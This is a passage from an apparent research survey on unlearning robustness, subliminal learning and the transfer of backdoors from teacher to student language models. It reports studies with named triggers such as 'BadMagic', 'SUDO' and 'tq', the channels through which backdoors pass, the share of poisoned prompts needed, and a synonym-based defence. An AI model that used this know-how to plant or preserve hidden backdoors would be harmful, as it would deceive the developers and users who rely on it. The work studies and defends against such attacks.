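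where σ² is the variance along the direction, T the number of attack steps and c a constant. If an attack reverses 95% of the change along a direction with a variance of 100, it reverses only about 3% along one with a variance of 1. MCU directs the unlearning into these low-variance directions. The table gives results in per cent for the cyberattack questions, where guessing would score 25. The basic method, MLP Breaking, changes what some of the network's layers output on hazardous text.

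| | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

These figures are a serious challenge to Lee's view, because the model is four times the size of Gemma-2-2B and lost almost no general knowledge. But both groups used Deeb and Roger's test, in which the attacker never trains on the answers, whereas Lee and colleagues let the attacker train directly on the unwanted subject and measured how long relearning took. Removing a set of facts may also be easier than removing a language. CIR and MCU might fail on Korean, and nobody seems to have tested them on it.

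Researchers also disagree about how much the size of the damage to a model's weights matters. Siddiqui and colleagues found that models resist relearning better the further unlearning moves their weights, which fits with UNDO. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object that random changes can also move the weights far while only wrecking the model. They propose a score that is high when the changes fall on weights more important to the forget set than to the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models that still worked, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge an attack recovered, where −1 would be perfect prediction. The correlation for distance alone was −0.36, and it weakened to −0.10 without the models made by their own method.

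UNDO shrinks all weights by the same fraction, so much of the repair it needs may be for damage that did nothing to remove the capability. More selective damage might need less repair, but it can still make the model less accurate. When Chen and colleagues set selected weights to zero in a model with 14 billion weights, its MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

### Subliminal learning and the noised copy

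Lee draws on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, to explain why a fresh student does not acquire its teacher's hidden capabilities. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A model instructed to love cats continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the model on the rest. The second copy answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

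The theory behind this result assumes that the two models start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change Δ. On any input, their outputs differ by approximately JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this direction with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights and whatever traits they contain. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different initial weights, and Lee concludes that a fresh student is safe. He suggests that distillation could also help with a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because a fresh student would learn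 the pretence but not the model's real aims.

That conclusion looks too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer, though much weaker, between models that differed in their initial weights, training data, size and even architecture. They fine-tuned students with 160 million weights on a teacher's numbers and looked at those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points and a largest rise of 61.1. But all these students had already been trained on ordinary text, so none was the blank network Lee has in mind.

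UNDO's student starts as a damaged copy of its teacher. In the Gemma test, each of its weights started at three quarters of the teacher's value. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) says the theory applies when a student starts "sufficiently close" to its teacher, and a copy shrunk by a quarter may qualify. If it does, distillation on harmless text could pull the copy back towards the unlearned model's weights, where the suppressed capability remains. In the small models, robustness kept rising with α, so this pull does not cancel the benefit of heavy damage. It could still weaken UNDO at the low values of α that Gemma could tolerate, and Lee and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved back.

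Subliminal learning also depends on how the student trains. UNDO trains all the weights, and the evidence for that case is mixed. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, and occurred only with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to fixed weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer with full fine-tuning in one of their small models. They also found it in logit distillation, the kind UNDO uses, where it took less training than with generated numbers. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss reduced the transfer sharply but did not eliminate it when teacher and student came from the same model.

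## When backdoors pass from teacher to student, late 2025 to 2026

Developers of small language models often distil them from a larger model that somebody else trained. If that teacher has a backdoor, the student may acquire it, and between October 2025 and November 2026 several groups measured how often this happens. Their students started as ordinary pretrained models without a backdoor, so any backdoor they had afterwards came from the distillation. The studies differed most in how much of the trigger the distillation prompts contained: none, parts of it, or the whole trigger in a few prompts.

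### Rare triggers and common words

De Muri and colleagues began with six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had published. In each, a trigger stops the model from refusing harmful requests. They used logit distillation to train a clean Llama 2 on each teacher, with prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. They then tried 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger. The table gives attack success rates and, in brackets, false trigger rates, both in per cent.

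| Trigger | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 23.3 (2.7) | 0.7 (3.0) |
| Any one of "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" | 10.3 (5.0) | 4.3 (4.3) |
| All three of those together | 36.7 (5.3) | 3.7 (4.3) |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0 (4.7) | 5.7 (3.7) |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 19.3 (3.3) | 5.0 (2.0) |
| "SUDO" | 93.3 (12.7) | 2.0 (1.3) |

No student's attack success rate exceeded its false trigger rate by more than 3 points. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, which left little to transfer, but the one strong backdoor disappeared from its student just as completely. These results fit De Muri and colleagues' point about rare tokens, since the trigger words almost never occur in Alpaca's instructions.

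By contrast, backdoors tied to common words reached an attack success rate of about 60% in the students. The distillation prompts often contained parts of the trigger, but rarely or never the whole. De Muri and colleagues argue that part of the trigger is enough to shift the teacher's probabilities towards the hidden behaviour, even while the teacher's visible answer stays normal, and that the student learns from this shift. In support, they removed every prompt containing a trigger word and found that transfer grew stronger as they gradually put these prompts back.

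Some of the high figures are misleading without the false trigger rate. One Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so distillation had mainly damaged its safety training. The evidence is clearer for a backdoor that makes the model answer in French. Across three pairs of models, students answered in French 49.7% to 68.6% of the time with the trigger and at most 3.3% without it. The highest figure came from a Llama 2 teacher and a Mistral student. They have different developers and base models, so subliminal learning between near-identical networks is an unlikely explanation.

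*Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) showed that a backdoor can even lie dormant in a teacher and become active only in its student, with clean distillation data. Ge and colleagues' attack on image classifiers came four years earlier.

### The same text, with and without the probabilities

De Muri and colleagues used only logit distillation. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared it with sequence distillation on the same text. Their backdoor has the opposite effect, making the model refuse harmless requests. Each teacher answered 3,000 ordinary questions from the public Dolly dataset and wrote 3,000 number sequences. Some students trained only on this text, while others trained to match the teacher's probabilities at every position in it.

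The table shows the percentage of requests containing the trigger that the students refused, averaged over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. The rare triggers were "BadMagic" and two five-digit numbers.

| Training | Trigger made of common words | Rare triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Number sequences, sequence distillation | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Number sequences, logit distillation | 5.0 | 11.5 |
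| Ordinary answers, sequence distillation | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary answers, logit distillation | 57.5 | 22.2 |

Sequence distillation transferred essentially nothing. Logit distillation on ordinary answers transferred the common-word backdoor to every student, at rates from 19.0% to 85.5%, while the students refused 4% to 6% of trigger-free requests. It also produced refusal rates of 6.5% to 46.0% on requests with the rare triggers, which had not transferred in De Muri and colleagues' experiments.

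The rare-trigger result may not be a backdoor in the strict sense. Mansurov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response was a refusal, and its labels matched human ones in 98% of 50 sampled cases. But no student ever produced the exact sentence that the teachers used. Some gave their own reasons, such as that "BadMagic" is not valid in a database query, which is a fair objection. The original models answered these requests, so distillation had changed something. It may have taught the students to refuse when they see this particular trigger, or only to refuse anything odd. Testing other odd strings would have distinguished the two. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

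Benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on the questions of GPQA, a difficult science test, and distilled them on the same kinds of unrelated text. The students' average accuracy rose from 26.3% to between 28.2% and 31.1%. On ARC-Challenge, an easier science test, it rose from 72.7% to between 74.7% and 75.9%. The contrast with backdoors probably arises because fine-tuning on a benchmark shifts a teacher's outputs on many inputs, whereas a backdoor barely affects them unless the trigger is present.

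A small Qwen student gained 3.5 points on GPQA from the benchmark-trained teacher's number sequences and 2.0 points from those of a teacher without that training, a difference of three questions out of 198. The gap between teachers was larger on ARC-Challenge, where the student scored 56.3% and 47.4% respectively. These results don't test unlearning, because nobody had suppressed the teachers' knowledge, and they would answer the benchmark questions whenever asked.

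### A backdoor transferred through numbers

Number sequences barely transmitted the common-word backdoor in Mansurov and colleagues' work, but they did transmit a backdoor in a larger experiment. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. The student started from the same base model and trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number sequences containing neither names nor French. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teacher had not trained on.

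This result is an exception to the rule that a backdoor needs at least part of its trigger in the distillation data. Dubiński and colleagues used 30 times as many sequences as Mansurov and colleagues, and a trigger that covers a whole category of words. They also trained only a small LoRA add-on, where subliminal learning occurs most reliably. The backdoor also transferred through generated text alone, without the probabilities, but that required 4.5 million sequences and a different kind of teacher. The finding adds to the concern that UNDO's damaged copy could pick up hidden traits from its teacher, although UNDO does not use LoRA.

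### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data?

In practice, some distillation prompts may contain the whole trigger, for instance because an attacker has planted them on websites where the developer collects data. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Inherited or Learned?*, with the meaningless string "tq" as the trigger and a fixed refusal as the hidden behaviour. They distilled teachers of 3 to 4 billion weights into students of 0.5 to 1 billion, using 3,000 prompts, 150 of which (5%) contained the trigger. The loss used both the teacher's text and its probabilities.

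To find out whether a model reacts to "tq" or to any odd string, they also tested six control strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv". They define selectivity as

S = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the control strings

A model that refuses only on the trigger has a selectivity of 1, and one that refuses equally on every odd string has a selectivity of 0. With the trigger at random positions in the prompt, the Qwen models gave:

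Teacher: 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45

Student: 0.16 − 0.19 = −0.03

The teacher refused only 2% of unmodified prompts, so its backdoor would have looked precise by the usual false trigger rate, but it also refused half of the prompts with a wrong string. The student refused slightly more often with the trigger than on unmodified prompts (16% against 12%), but no more often than with the control strings, so it had not inherited the backdoor.

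Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. They paired the clean prompts with human-written answers and the 150 prompts containing the trigger with the fixed refusal. The table gives average selectivity over three sets of models.

| Models and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
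| Qwen, end of prompt | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end of prompt | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end of prompt | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With the trigger at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one. The Llama students were also far more selective than their teachers. Evidently 150 consistent examples were enough for them to learn the association. The Qwen student, which was the smallest, did need a teacher, as did the Llama and Gemma students when the trigger's position varied.

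The comparison shows that a student can learn which inputs should trigger the refusal from examples alone, without a teacher. A backdoored teacher can still do harm, because in distillation the teacher generates those examples, whereas here the experimenters supplied them. A clean teacher would presumably have answered the 150 prompts normally, leaving the student no refusals to learn from.

When Sumit and colleagues put the trigger at the end of the prompt, the Gemma students refused 85% to 88% of the time. When they moved it to the middle, the students refused only 10% to 14% of the time, while their teachers still refused 44% to 89% of the time. An auditor who tested only the middle position would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

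Sequence distillation gave much less protection here than in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments. When 5% of the prompts ended with the trigger, Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text refused on the trigger 62% of the time, compared with 95% for students that also learned from the teacher's probabilities. Removing the triggered prompts was far more effective, leaving selectivity within 0.004 of zero in every model family, even when students learned from the probabilities. For Qwen, 60 triggered prompts had almost no effect, but 150 had an effect.

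### When the student writes the text

All the methods described so far train the student on text that the teacher or someone else wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt. At each position in that answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. Developers like this method because the student gets corrections on the kind of text it will produce.

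The loss is usually reverse KL, which swaps teacher and student in the formula for forward KL. This weights each token by the student's probability, so the loss is largest when the student assigns a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher.

*On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with three others. The backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. The whole trigger appeared in 2% of the 9,600 prompts. The teacher and student were both versions of Llama-3.2-3B.

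| Method | Who wrote the training text | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Logit distillation, forward KL | Teacher | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Sequence distillation | Teacher | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Logit distillation, reverse KL | Teacher | 53.3% | 16.7% |

Reverse KL on the teacher's text gave the lowest attack success rate of the four, so the loss alone cannot explain the strength of on-policy distillation. The student's own text seems to make the difference. The backdoor can pass on even if the teacher never encourages a harmful answer from the student. When Fu and colleagues deleted all harmful answers before the teacher assessed them, the backdoor still passed on, and adding more triggered prompts strengthened it in much the same way. With 0.5% of prompts triggered, attack success was already 31.7% to 71.7% across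 four pairs of models, the largest pairing a teacher of 32 billion weights with a student of 8 billion.

To locate the signal, Fu and colleagues ran the teacher on two versions of each prompt, one with the trigger and one without. They averaged the two sets of log probabilities, rescaled the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, and used them as the target for both versions. This target keeps the teacher's general preferences but removes its reaction to the trigger. For example, if the teacher starts a compliant answer with probability 0.8 when the trigger is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and otherwise refuses, the target for both versions is 0.5 for complying and 0.5 for refusing.

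With this target, the gap between the attack success rate and the false trigger rate fell almost to zero. In another test, Fu and colleagues kept the teacher's reaction but reversed it for half of the pairs, so that it no longer consistently accompanied the trigger. The gap again shrank, and for some models became negative. The student therefore learns the backdoor from a consistent difference in the teacher's probabilities, even without harmful answers to copy.

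They built a defence on this finding. It replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and runs the teacher on both versions. If the teacher's probabilities at some position differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from the probabilities for the rewritten prompt. This lowered the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0% and the false trigger rate from 15.8% to 5.0%. With ONION, a filter for out-of-place words that was the best existing defence they tried, the rates were 30.8% and 21.7%.

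A stricter threshold removes more of the backdoor but also more of the teacher's useful guidance:

| Threshold | Attack success rate | MMLU | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 53.2% | 55.7% |
| 0.0025 (recommended) | 15.0% | 59.8% | 71.3% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 64.3% | 78.1% |

The defence's main weakness is that it searches only for uncommon words, so it would probably miss the common-word triggers that De Muri and colleagues found to transfer best.

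### Which channels and which data let a backdoor through

Arranged by what the distillation prompts contained, the attack success rates in students form a fairly clear pattern. (Sumit and colleagues' figures for logit distillation come from their combined loss.)

| Prompts contained | Sequence distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, or almost none | 0–5.5% (Mansurov and colleagues) | 0.7–5.7% (De Muri and colleagues); at most 2.4% (Sumit and colleagues); 6.5–46.0% (Mansurov and colleagues, ordinary answers) |
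| Parts of the trigger | 1.1% on average (Mansurov and colleagues, ordinary answers) | Up to about 60% (De Muri and colleagues); 57.5% on average (Mansurov and colleagues, ordinary answers) |
| The whole trigger in 2–5% of prompts | 56.7% (Fu and colleagues); 27–62% (Sumit and colleagues) | 61.7% (Fu and colleagues); 16–97% (Sumit and colleagues) |

Whether the student learns from the teacher's text or its probabilities matters most when the prompts contain only parts of the trigger. The teacher's text then looks normal and only its probabilities carry the backdoor, so sequence distillation, which uses only the text, blocks it. When the prompts contain the whole trigger, the hidden behaviour appears in the teacher's text and the student can learn it from there. Fu and colleagues' rates for sequence distillation and ordinary logit distillation differ by 5 points, less than the variation between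 their training runs.

The table's one conflict, over rare triggers absent from the prompts, may come from differences in scoring. Sumit and colleagues count a refusal only if it begins with the teacher's exact words, while Mansurov and colleagues accept any refusal. Mansurov and colleagues' students also score 0% when only the exact wording counts. De Muri and colleagues instead measured compliance with harmful requests, and it may be easier for a student to pick up a tendency to refuse than to lose one.

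The shares of triggered prompts are not directly comparable either. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, 2% meant 60 prompts and had almost no effect on Qwen, while in Fu and colleagues' it meant about 190. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples in training data matters more than their share. If the same is true of triggered prompts, a developer with millions of prompts could not assume that a tiny fraction of triggered ones would be harmless.
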